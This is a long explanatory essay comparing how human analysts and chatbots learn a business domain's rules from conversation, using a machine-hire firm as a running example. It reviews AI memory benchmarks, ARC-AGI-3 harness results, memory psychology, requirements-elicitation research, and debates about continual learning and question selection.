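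These tasks are deliberately extreme. The researchers discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidates because the fact was worded too much like the question, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users meet the problem. The scoring also had no penalty for needless warnings. Still, the result suggests an easy remedy for the hire firm, whose rules on closing, fees and disputes would fit comfortably into 200 lines.

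### Recalling one fact and combining several

Early memory tests mostly measured recall of stored facts. LoCoMo, published in 2024, consists of long chats written by two language models with invented personalities and life events, then corrected by people (*Hippocampus*, 2026). *AMA* (2026) reports that LoCoMo has ten conversations of about 16,600 tokens each, and that more than half of the 1,540 questions commonly used need only one piece of information. LongMemEval, also from 2024, has 500 questions about chats with an assistant, with about 115,000 tokens of history per question in its standard version. It also tests whether a system recognizes updated facts and reports when it has no answer.

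Many current models can read histories of this size all at once. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that when they do, scores increasingly reflect the model's reasoning rather than the design of its memory. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) adds that LoCoMo-style tests disclose the question type to the model and reward answers whose wording matches a reference.

*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) uses harder questions about the same kind of history. In one LoCoMo chat, a man called Nate says which futuristic game he has been playing, so one remark is enough to answer a question about it. But if he asks what he could play to get away from competition, the system has to list the games he plays and remove those he has played in tournaments. On questions like the second, Mem0's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 33.3%, though its stored notes were the same. A model that read the entire history still scored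 86.7%.

They also built ten histories of business travel, shopping and university courses, using invented names, and had a program derive the correct answers by logic. One question is how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country. No record gives the number, which depends on where Vera is based, which country each city is in, and a cancelled hotel booking that turns one foreign trip into a domestic one. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,503 such questions with its written reasoning switched off.

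| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Notes from one of four memory systems | 30.4–48.3% |
| Past sessions found by keyword search | 58.3% |
| The whole history | 79.8% |
| Only the records the answer depends on | 96.0% |

The model could evidently combine the facts once it had them. In a smaller test that gave it the whole history, turning on written reasoning raised its score from 80.0% to 93.3%.

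The first two rows make memory systems look worse than they are, because the keyword search returned whole sessions and so supplied much more text. Answering with keyword search cost $73.55, compared with $9 to $38 for the memory systems. When Gao and colleagues allowed every method 16,000 tokens, keyword search scored 78.8% and Mem0 scored 77.3%, a negligible difference on 400 questions.

Their diagnosis of the errors is more useful. For each wrong answer, they asked the memory system separately about the intermediate facts the answer depended on. In 61 to 85% of cases, the system could supply at least one missing fact when asked directly, just as the clerk could get the late-fee rule by asking for it. Assembling the answer from the replies to these separate questions raised accuracy by up to 30 points. However, the benchmark provided the questions. A real system would have to infer that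 a question about a dispute depends on the late-fee rule.

Another successor to the early tests, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), covers work rather than chat. It tests whether memory can make an AI agent as useful as an experienced colleague. Its 451 questions concern how particular websites behave, including their usual procedures and common traps. The evidence is in records of earlier agents' work on those sites, which run to as many as 115 million tokens, more than any model could read at once. The best method kept the records as files and sent a coding agent to search them. It scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the strongest baseline that used ordinary retrieval. Codex without any special preparation reached 69.3%, at about three minutes per question. The average question needs only 1.4 of the records, so much of the difficulty is still in finding the right ones.

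*MemoryArena* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether agents act on what they have stored. Each task runs over several linked sessions, so an agent might buy a camera in one and a lens that fits it in the next. Systems with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo completed few of these tasks, and average success was between 9 and 20% for every method. No agent produced a complete group travel plan, although GPT-5-mini's plans met about half of the individual conditions. With a specialised memory system, GPT-5-mini scored 12 to 14% overall, slightly worse than the 16% it achieved with its raw history in context. Memory did help in long web searches, where Mem0 raised success from 6% to 24%. In tasks that depended on exact earlier details, retrieving the original text worked better than condensing it.

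### Lost exceptions and outdated rules

Condensing text tends to drop exceptions such as the expert's remark about disputes. When Gao and colleagues asked directly for individual items, Mem0 returned 90% of plain facts but only 17% of rules, and another system, LightMem, returned 8% of rules. Keyword search over the original text returned 92%. *PACMI* (2026) points out that a model may also introduce new errors each time it rewrites its notes.

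A correction can also be saved without replacing the rule it corrects. The expert's first statement about closing matches a question about closing at least as well as the later exception does, so a search may return only the first statement. *PACMI* warns that relevance can't solve this, since an outdated note often remains highly relevant. Deleting old notes is not always right either. If the hire firm changes its policy in June, a clerk who checks a bill from March still needs the March rule, so each note should have a date.

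Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. A user says that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. The system then faces three kinds of question:

- whether he still cycles to work
- a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
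- a request for a commuting plan for the week.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the highest of the models that read the whole history. When the two remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives, it recognised the change 92% of the time if asked directly. When a question assumed the old state still held, it rejected the question only 30% of the time. A clerk at the hire firm might write, "Since the hire closed when we sent the invoice, please tell the customer that her late fees have stopped." The chatbot may well write the letter, even with the rule about disputes in its context.

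The five existing memory systems in this test scored between 5 and 18%, but they all ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model that scored only 8.7% without them. LightMem, one of the five, retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question. Even with that remark retrieved, it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the questions worded as if the old state still held. When saving new remarks, it often found the older note that they affected, but it marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. Whenever Chao and colleagues' own prototype saves something, it decides which older notes still hold. It scored 68.0% with the same model.

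Some of the scenarios require a rather bold inference. In one, a scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to show that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday. A system that silently revised its notes on such evidence would make new mistakes, so it would be safer to ask the user.

The expert's remark about disputes changes one rule explicitly and others only by implication. Gao and colleagues tested both kinds of change by repeating questions as the history of records grew. The memory systems updated a previously correct answer 82.4% of the time when a new record stated the changed answer, but 41.1% of the time when the change only followed from other records. The first figure comes from only 18 changes, but the gap is wide. A memory system would need to record that late fees and deposits depend on the definition of "closed", so that it could check them whenever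 the definition changed.

Models can also use notes where they don't belong. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, treats any note at the start of its context as important and always finds a way to mention it. If the hire firm also sells used machines, a model could put the firm's rule on disputed invoices into a sales contract unless the note limits the rule to hires.

### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

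The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar games in March 2026 with *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player gets no instructions and must work out by playing what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory, exploration and planning among the abilities the benchmark was meant to test. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. The benchmark is a fairly direct test of whether an AI system can form a working model of a new but very small domain while its weights stay fixed.

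Early scores were low, at 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI examined the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the harness kept the reasoning and condensed older messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

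OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but the foundation found a large effect too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, with retained reasoning and compaction. These are some of the scores:

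| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two figures come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

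The model and the games were the same in both columns, so much of the difference must come from what the software kept. Astra did almost equally well at every level of effort when its context was well managed, but scored more than 30 points lower with notes alone, even at maximum effort. It's unclear exactly what the notes were missing, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of retained reasoning from that of compaction, and ARC Prize could not see the retained reasoning.

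These results are strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot form a structured model of a new domain while in use. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. It used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels when run at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness.

It is much easier to learn from a game than from an expert. ARC Prize notes that these environments are deterministic and closed-ended. Every move gets an immediate and accurate response, the rules don't change without notice, and completing a level confirms that the player has understood enough. The hire firm's expert forgets exceptions and has limited patience for questions. If the chatbot wrongly assumes that returning a machine stops the late fees, it may not find out until a customer complains. There may also be no correct answer yet, because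 the firm has never decided whether to charge late fees during a dispute.

### Would better notes be enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good notes and long contexts can do most of what people want from changing a model's weights. It gives a rough calculation for a model with a million-token context, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, they would take 500 days. By then the developer would probably have released a better model, which could take over the notes and compress them.

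The essay argues that today's notes work poorly because current models aren't yet good enough at writing or using them. To write a useful note, a model has to judge which of its knowledge came from the conversation, and how a fresh copy that hasn't seen the conversation will understand the note. Developers could train this directly by rewarding a model when a fresh copy does well with its notes, on both similar and unrelated tasks, and penalising long notes. The essay presents this scheme as a sketch and doesn't report any test of it.

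The evidence supports this view for a domain the size of the hire firm's. Models answered 96% of Gao and colleagues' questions when they had the right records, and a plain file closed most of the gap in Li, Du and colleagues' test. If all the rules fit in the context, the software doesn't need to search for them.

Longer contexts don't remove every problem, though. In the tests of outdated remarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the complete history and still failed almost half the time. Astra's results also show that a very capable model can leave a lot out of its own notes, even about a small game with fixed rules. This makes Naur's doubt about documentation harder to dismiss, though it isn't evidence against written notes in general, since compaction also relies on a summary. The essay also concedes that a model's general ability improves only when a new version comes out, so after a year at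 the hire firm, the same chatbot would have fuller notes but would be no better at reading them.

The balance also depends on the size of the domain. A hospital's admission rules would not fit in 200 lines, so the software would again have to select which rules to give the model.

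## How people learn a domain, and where chatbots differ

An analyst who spent that year at the hire firm would also have fuller notes, and she would read them better because the work would have changed how she thinks about hires. Psychologists can partly explain how this happens. They have also documented how often it goes wrong, and a fair comparison with a chatbot has to include those failures.

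### A few things in mind at once

On her first morning, the analyst's main limit is working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind while thinking. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that it holds about four items when people cannot rehearse or group them. One machine rental can exceed that: the customer has the machine, the return date has passed, the firm has sent an invoice, the customer disputes it, late fees are adding up and the firm holds a deposit.

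People get round the limit on working memory by chunking, which means treating several items as one familiar unit. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed this in 1973 with a chess master, a good club player and a beginner. Each saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Of about 25 pieces, the master placed roughly 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the others, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage even then. The master's advantage came from recognising groups of pieces, each of which took up only one place in his working memory, rather than from a better memory in general.

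After a few weeks, the analyst likewise hears "overdue, invoiced, in dispute" as one kind of case, so she has attention left to wonder why the customer should pay for the firm's slowness. But if she formed her chunks before the expert mentioned disputes, she may keep treating every invoiced hire as closed without noticing that she is applying a rule.

A chatbot has no bottleneck this narrow, because attention can reach any part of the conversation in its context. But it may not use what it holds, as the inert maps of word grids showed. Training has also given it something like chunks for common ideas, such as an invoice, but talking to the hire firm's expert doesn't add new chunks to its weights.

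### Fast storage and slow integration

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides. Afterwards Molaison could still hold a conversation and remembered much of his earlier life, but he could hardly form new memories of facts and events. The hippocampus therefore seems necessary for storing new experiences but much less so for keeping old ones.

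In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a reason for this division in their theory of complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns that overlap little, so one memory doesn't overwrite another. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and stores memories in shared connections, which lets it pick up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays recent experiences, partly during sleep, mixed with older memories, and each replay changes the neocortex a little.

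They illustrated the theory with a small artificial network that had learned facts about animals and plants. They then trained it on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick but damaged what the network had learned about other animals. Mixing the penguin with the earlier examples took longer but did little damage.

Later work revised the theory's account of learning speed. In 2007 Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues spent several weeks training rats to find differently flavoured foods at different places in an arena. The rats could then learn two new pairs of flavour and place in a single session. They still remembered these pairs after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later, so other parts of the brain must have taken over the memory within that time. McClelland found in simulations that his kind of network also learns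 quickly, with little damage, when new facts fit what it already knows. A 2016 revision of the theory by Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland included this finding and also gave the hippocampus some part in generalising. An analyst who has worked for three hire firms should thus learn most of a fourth firm's rules quickly, but take longer to learn its definition of "closed", which conflicts with what they already know.

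Language models lack this second stage. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes their memory as superhuman in two forms, weights and context, but with no pathway between them, and compares this to anterograde amnesia, Molaison's condition. Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, adds that brains have no such sharp boundary, because their connections change over timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. He thinks models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and learning it may improve her grasp of the earlier ones. Models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they do not learn an entirely new domain as efficiently as that experience might suggest. This is his expert judgment, and he gives no measurements comparing people and models.

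### Forgetting, false memories and corrections that fail

People retain only some of what they hear as they slowly integrate it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experiments on forgetting in 1885, learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when relearning them. He saved a little under half after an hour, about a third after a day and about a fifth after a month. People remember meaningful material longer, but an analyst who took no notes on Friday would have forgotten much of the detail by Monday. A chatbot, by contrast, has every word of a conversation available while the conversation stays in its context.

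People also remember things that nobody said. In a 1995 study, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read out lists of words such as "bed, rest, awake, dream", all related to "sleep", which was not on the list. In their first experiment, people wrote down the missing word 40% of the time, about as often as words from the middle of the list. At most hire firms, late fees stop when the customer returns the machine, so the analyst could easily remember the expert saying so even if the expert never did. A chatbot's training makes it prone to the same mistake.

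People also struggle with corrections. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, they read that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Even readers who remembered the correction often used the gas cylinders to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with signs of another possible cause, such as arson.

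Here people fail the second test of a domain model, which is to carry a revision through to everything that depends on it. This also suggests that a correction works better when it gives the analyst a replacement for the wrong answer. "A disputed invoice does not close a hire" removes one answer without supplying another. If the expert added that such a hire closes when the accounts office settles the dispute (supposing that is the firm's rule), the analyst would probably stop relying on the old version sooner.

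### What the documents leave out

Notes protect against forgetting, but they may not pass understanding on to another person. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) considers the programmers' theory more important than the code because programs have to change as demands change. He takes the term "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Barn and Clark explain that a person with a theory in Ryle's sense knows how to do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. For Naur, a programmer with the theory can relate each part of the program to the world it deals with, explain its design, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does.

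His main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full program text, extensive documentation and advice from group A. Even so, as Naur tells it, several of group B's major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Group A saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

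Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. This becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive the program, a new team must rebuild the theory.

The compiler story is one anecdote without measurements. If it is typical, good notes will not give next week's chatbot everything that this week's had. But group B were skilled people who kept learning throughout, and they also failed to use the written material they had. Their failure seems similar to a model's failure to apply a rule that is in its context.

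### Checking understanding as the conversation goes

People repair many misunderstandings within seconds. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) explains this through common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. In one example, Alan stumbles while asking whether Barbara and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?", he confirms with "yeah", and then she answers no.

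Clark and Brennan divide such a contribution into a presentation phase, in which the speaker offers something for the listener to consider, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood it. Barbara's question shows that she has not yet understood, and her "no" both answers Alan and shows that she now has. People need to understand each other only well enough for their present purpose, so a billing specification requires more checking than small talk.

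At the hire firm, the analyst might frown when the expert says that invoicing closes a hire, or ask, "So the digger could still be on site and the hire is closed?" The expert can tell from either reaction where to explain more. This kind of checking takes more effort in a typed conversation, because neither side can see the other frown or interrupt mid-sentence. But both can reread what the other wrote and revise their own words before sending them.

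*The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023) uses another of Clark's distinctions, between communal common ground, which members of a culture or profession share, and personal common ground, which comes from experiences two people have had together. A chatbot's training supplies much that can serve as communal common ground, but the chatbot has personal common ground with a user only for as long as the conversation or its notes last. This matters because people say less as their common ground grows. Two clerks who have worked together for years might settle a case with "same as the Harris job", which an outsider wouldn't understand.

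Skantze and Doğruöz also argue that both parties need to know what a conversation is for. In earlier work, they classified chats with Google's Meena, a chatbot whose users could talk about anything, and almost all of the chats were small talk. The same was true of chats between Google employees whom the company had connected at random. Meena dates from 2020, but the human chats suggest that people kept to small talk because the conversations lacked a purpose, whatever the quality of the chatbot. The hire firm should therefore tell both the expert and the chatbot at the start that they are producing a billing specification.

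### What prior knowledge does to an interview

Analysts often arrive with common ground from earlier projects. Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, examined its effects on two successive classes of final-year information systems students, 69 people in all. The students interviewed each other in class, with one playing the customer, and later went in small teams to interview real customers. The researchers sorted the interviewers by how well they knew the domain and counted two kinds of question. A specific question for a library system would be what happens when a reader doesn't return a book on time. A general one, such as how many people will use the system, would suit almost any project. These are the average numbers per interview:

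| Setting | Knowledge of the domain | Interviews | Specific questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class exercise | Low | 28 | 1.68 | 9.43 |
| Class exercise | High | 28 | 2.57 | 8.75 |
| Real customers | Low | 12 | 1.00 | 8.33 |
| Real customers | High | 9 | 4.67 | 6.44 |

The differences in specific questions were statistically significant in both settings, but the differences in general questions were not. So students who lacked knowledge did not make up for it by asking more general questions.

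The subject may explain part of the gap in the class result, because in the second year all the knowledgeable interviewers asked about university registration and all the others asked about biomedical experiments. The study also counted questions but did not measure how good the resulting requirements were.

In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo had postgraduate students interview a customer for up to 30 minutes and write a report, then calculated what percentage of the domain's concepts and processes each student had captured. Neither experiment alone found a significant effect of domain knowledge, but the two combined showed a small benefit. Results also differed greatly depending on who played the customer, so comparing two chatbots could mislead if each interviews a different expert.

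### What experts omit and analysts assume

The customer matters so much partly because experts leave things out. Hadar and colleagues cite earlier work on requirements that experts don't mention because they seem too obvious, and on others that experts have forgotten or never knew about. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2016), Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi studied 34 interviews at the stage when requirements are still tacit ideas. An ambiguity can be useful at that stage if the analyst notices it, because asking customers which meaning they intend may bring out something they would not have thought to say.

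Analysts who know the domain have the opposite fault of supplying answers themselves. The students in the Hadar study made 222 statements about the benefits of domain knowledge and only 17 about its drawbacks, but 15 of the 17 came from students who had the knowledge. These students described fixed opinions, questions they had skipped as trivial, and clashes between their view and the customer's. One admitted to effectively deciding the answer for the customer.

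The researchers then interviewed five analysts with 8 to 16 years' experience, who took the drawbacks more seriously. All five brought up the fixed point of view before the researchers did. "Sometimes I don't even let the customer complete the sentence", one said. Another said the motive was commercial, because copying the previous project is the quickest way to get the customer's money.

People may not be able to prevent this just by trying. Hadar and colleagues cite psychological experiments on creative puzzles in which knowing a subject led people toward a wrong answer. The most knowledgeable people solved fewer of these puzzles than people who knew a little, and warning them not to rely on what they knew did not help.

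Daniel Berry, one of the researchers behind the traffic-light example, recommends that teams include a "smart ignoramus", an able person new to the field who will ask about what the others take for granted. His experiments with Ali Niknafs, which Aranda and colleagues review, offer mixed support for this. In the first, brainstorming teams produced more ideas when they included people ignorant of the domain. An exact repetition found no significant effect, although the combined results still favoured teams with at least one such person. A chatbot is poorly suited to this role because it brings expectations about almost every field from its training, like a consultant who has done many similar projects.

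### Would a chatbot improve on the job?

The consultant would still get better at this firm's work from month to month. In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel argues that employees are valuable because they improve in this way, and that language models lack this ability. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast, and he rated them 5 out of 10. A human editor who performed at that level would notice small failures and improve, but with a model Patel could only keep rewording his instructions.

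Patel compares this to an absurd way of teaching the saxophone. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play and fails, and the teacher improves the notes for a third. He thinks no student would ever learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

He accepts that models learn something within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one sometimes became good, but the next session started from nothing. Summaries did not solve this problem for him. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary had left out the reason for the change.

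The saxophone example makes Patel's argument look stronger than it is when applied to a specification. Playing an instrument is a physical skill that words can barely convey, whereas most of the hire firm's rules can be written down. Naur's compiler example supports Patel's argument better, because the second group was already skilled and the knowledge was of a kind that people do write down.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, is less pessimistic in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and calls the lost writing style a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have used the tool better. Another reply is that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's own podcast tasks, and that a model could run the training itself, though nobody offers this as an easy product. On this view, people and models both learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting,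 so the difference is one of degree. Models do this less well because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example.

Nobody seems to have tested this on Patel's tasks, though it is plausible there because a podcast produces hundreds of pairs of raw and edited transcripts to train on. The hire firm has a single definition of "closed" and no past specifications, so an automated training loop would have much less data to learn from, whichever continual-learning method it used.

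Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* addresses the same question with a story about a biologist. Part of her work is deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel argues that people just pick up such tasks, while building a training procedure for each one would cost more than it was worth, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and each job contains many small tasks like this.

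He also points out that developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, which he argues would be pointless if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He concedes that it makes sense to train common skills once, for everyone, which weakens the inference. In June he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December he expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, and thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

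### How much data people and models need

Patel's third essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), compares how much data people and models learn from. He estimates that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the best models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold.

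One objection is that larger models learn more from the same data, so the gap might close as they grow. Patel answers with a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is a part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and the most economical balance of N and D, the term for size is about 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss, which would allow the developer to use less data by a factor of

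1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. Either figure is tiny compared with a gap of 50,000, if the formula holds so far beyond the models the researchers fitted it to.

A second objection is that evolution has already done most of a person's training. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain the equivalent of trained weights. He accepts that it could still contain good rules for learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an online essay, questions whether there is a real gap. It notes, for instance, that models need less fresh data if they go over the same data four times. One critic answers that this helps developers who are short of data but doesn't change how much experience the systems need.

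These figures all describe training. Within a conversation, a model can often apply a rule after reading it once, much as an analyst can. The data gap helps explain why training a model's weights is so expensive, but it does not show that a chatbot needs thousands of examples before using the expert's definition of "closed".

### Person and chatbot compared

The table compares an analyst with a current chatbot whose weights stay fixed. "Separate tests" means researchers have measured people and models, but on different tasks.

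| | Person | Chatbot | Better at present | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of intake | Reads about 240 words a minute | Can process a long manual in minutes | Chatbot | Separate tests |
| Capacity | About four chunks in mind, with years of experience behind them | Up to a million tokens in context, which it uses unevenly | Chatbot, for raw text | Separate tests |
| Persistence | Lasts for years, with gaps and false memories | Exact while in context, then whatever the notes keep and a search finds | Person for understanding, chatbot for exact wording in saved text | Separate tests |
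| Integration with older knowledge | Slow, but fast where new facts fit old ones | Only within the conversation, unless somebody trains the weights | Person | Mostly argued |
| Revision | The old version keeps its influence | Handles clear corrections well but often misses what they imply | Unclear | Separate tests |
| Checking of understanding | Constant and mutual, though confident analysts skip questions | Can ask, but often answers too early | Person | Mostly argued |
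| Learning by trying things | Can work a shift at the hire desk | Excellent at small games when the software keeps its reasoning | Chatbot in games, person at work | Games measured on the same tasks, work only argued |

People read far more slowly than chatbots. In Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of 190 studies, adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take more than 50 hours. If the hire firm has ten years of contracts and emails about disputes, the chatbot can go through far more of them than any analyst will.

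Only the game results come from testing people and models on the same task. No study seems to have given an analyst and a chatbot the same expert, late correction and questions a week later. Such a study would be fairly cheap to run, and without it the claim that people learn a domain from conversation better than chatbots do is plausible but untested.

Chatbots have another advantage over any single person because a developer can pool what thousands of copies learn. Some of Patel's critics argue that the copies together could learn a job faster than a person, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. Pooling could work for tasks that many customers share, such as reading invoices, but it would do little for this firm's definition of "closed", which the copies could learn only from this firm.

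## How chatbots ask for missing requirements

The hire firm's expert leaves things out without noticing, so the chatbot has to ask. A useful question depends on some idea of what is still unknown. The question "Is there anything else I should know?" requires no such idea, and the expert will probably say no. An interviewer would think to ask "Do late fees stop when the machine comes back?" only after noticing that the expert had named one event that stops the fees, and that there could be others.

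### How much an answer can tell

Information theory gives a way to compare questions. It measures uncertainty as entropy. If S is the specification the firm needs, and p(s) is the probability that the candidate s is the right one, the entropy is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

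EIG(q) = H(S) − E[H(S | answer)]

E stands for the average over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose three questions about the hire firm are still unanswered: whether returning the machine stops the late fees, whether a dispute that arrives a week after the invoice reopens the hire, and whether the firm refunds the fees if the customer wins. Each has two possible answers, so there are eight possible specifications. If they are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

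Asking whether returning the machine stops the fees leaves four specifications whatever the expert says. Two bits of uncertainty remain, so the question gains 1 bit. The chatbot could instead describe one complete specification and ask whether it is right. The expert says yes with probability 1/8, which leaves no uncertainty, and no with probability 7/8, which leaves seven specifications and log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. The gain is

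3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits

Three questions that each split the remaining specifications evenly are always enough to identify the right one. Asking about the specifications one by one takes 4.4 questions on average and sometimes seven. An open question such as "What makes the late fees stop?" can provide more than one bit of information because it has more than two possible answers.

Under this formula, prior knowledge can also keep the chatbot from asking a question. If training has made the chatbot 95% sure that returning the machine stops the fees, asking about it gains only 0.29 bits, and almost any other question scores higher. The confident analysts who skipped questions as trivial may have been making a similar judgment. Expected information gain also ignores how serious a mistake would be, so a bit about the layout of the invoice counts as much as a bit about who owes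 money.

More seriously, the sum covers only the specifications the chatbot has thought of. Suppose the firm never charges more in late fees than the machine is worth, but none of the eight candidates mentions a cap. Three well-chosen questions will then reduce the entropy to zero, but the one remaining specification will be wrong because it lacks the cap. Saka's program could find the right rule by asking questions because that rule was among the 24 it started with. An interviewer can reserve some probability for "none of these" and ask open questions, but she can't calculate how much she will learn from them without knowing the possible answers.

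### Models as interviewers

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models uncover requirements that a customer has not stated. It uses 101 website projects from an existing benchmark. For each project, annotators wrote a complete specification and a short first request, such as one for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports, without saying what the reports should contain. Whatever the request left out became an implicit requirement. The 632 implicit requirements, about six per website, concern how visitors use the site, what content it shows or its visual style.

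A GPT-5 model played the customer (the paper gives its version as 5.1 in one place and 5.2 in another). It had the implicit requirements but revealed one only when a question touched on it. At each turn, the tested model either asked one question or ended the interview, for up to 20 turns. Another model judged each question, and the researchers computed three measures from its judgments.

The implicit requirements elicitation ratio (IRE) is the share of implicit requirements that the interviewer has uncovered by the end:

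IRE = requirements uncovered / all implicit requirements

The effective strategy ratio (ESR) treats two kinds of question separately. Clarifying questions ask about something the customer has already mentioned, and probing questions look for new or more detailed information. For each kind,

ESR = questions that uncovered at least one requirement / all questions of that kind

The turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR) rewards asking the important questions early. If h_i is 1 when question i hits an implicit requirement and 0 otherwise, n is the number of questions and K is the number of implicit requirements, then

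TKQR = [Σ h_i / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

The upper sum runs over all n questions. The lower sum stops at n or K, whichever is smaller, and represents an interviewer who hits a requirement with every question. Suppose a model asks four questions about a site with three implicit requirements and hits one with its first question and another with its fourth. The upper sum is 1 + 0.43 and the lower is 1 + 0.63 + 0.50, so the TKQR is 0.67. Hitting the same two requirements with the first two questions would raise the TKQR to 0.77 but leave the IRE at 2/3.

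Jin and colleagues ran each model twice. In the first setup the model asked its questions directly, and in the second it wrote out its reasoning before each question. Each cell shows the result without written reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Turns | IRE | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 19.98 → 8.12 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.09 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.36 → 5.94 | 0.08 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.28 |
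| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.76 → 6.85 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.11 → 0.18 |
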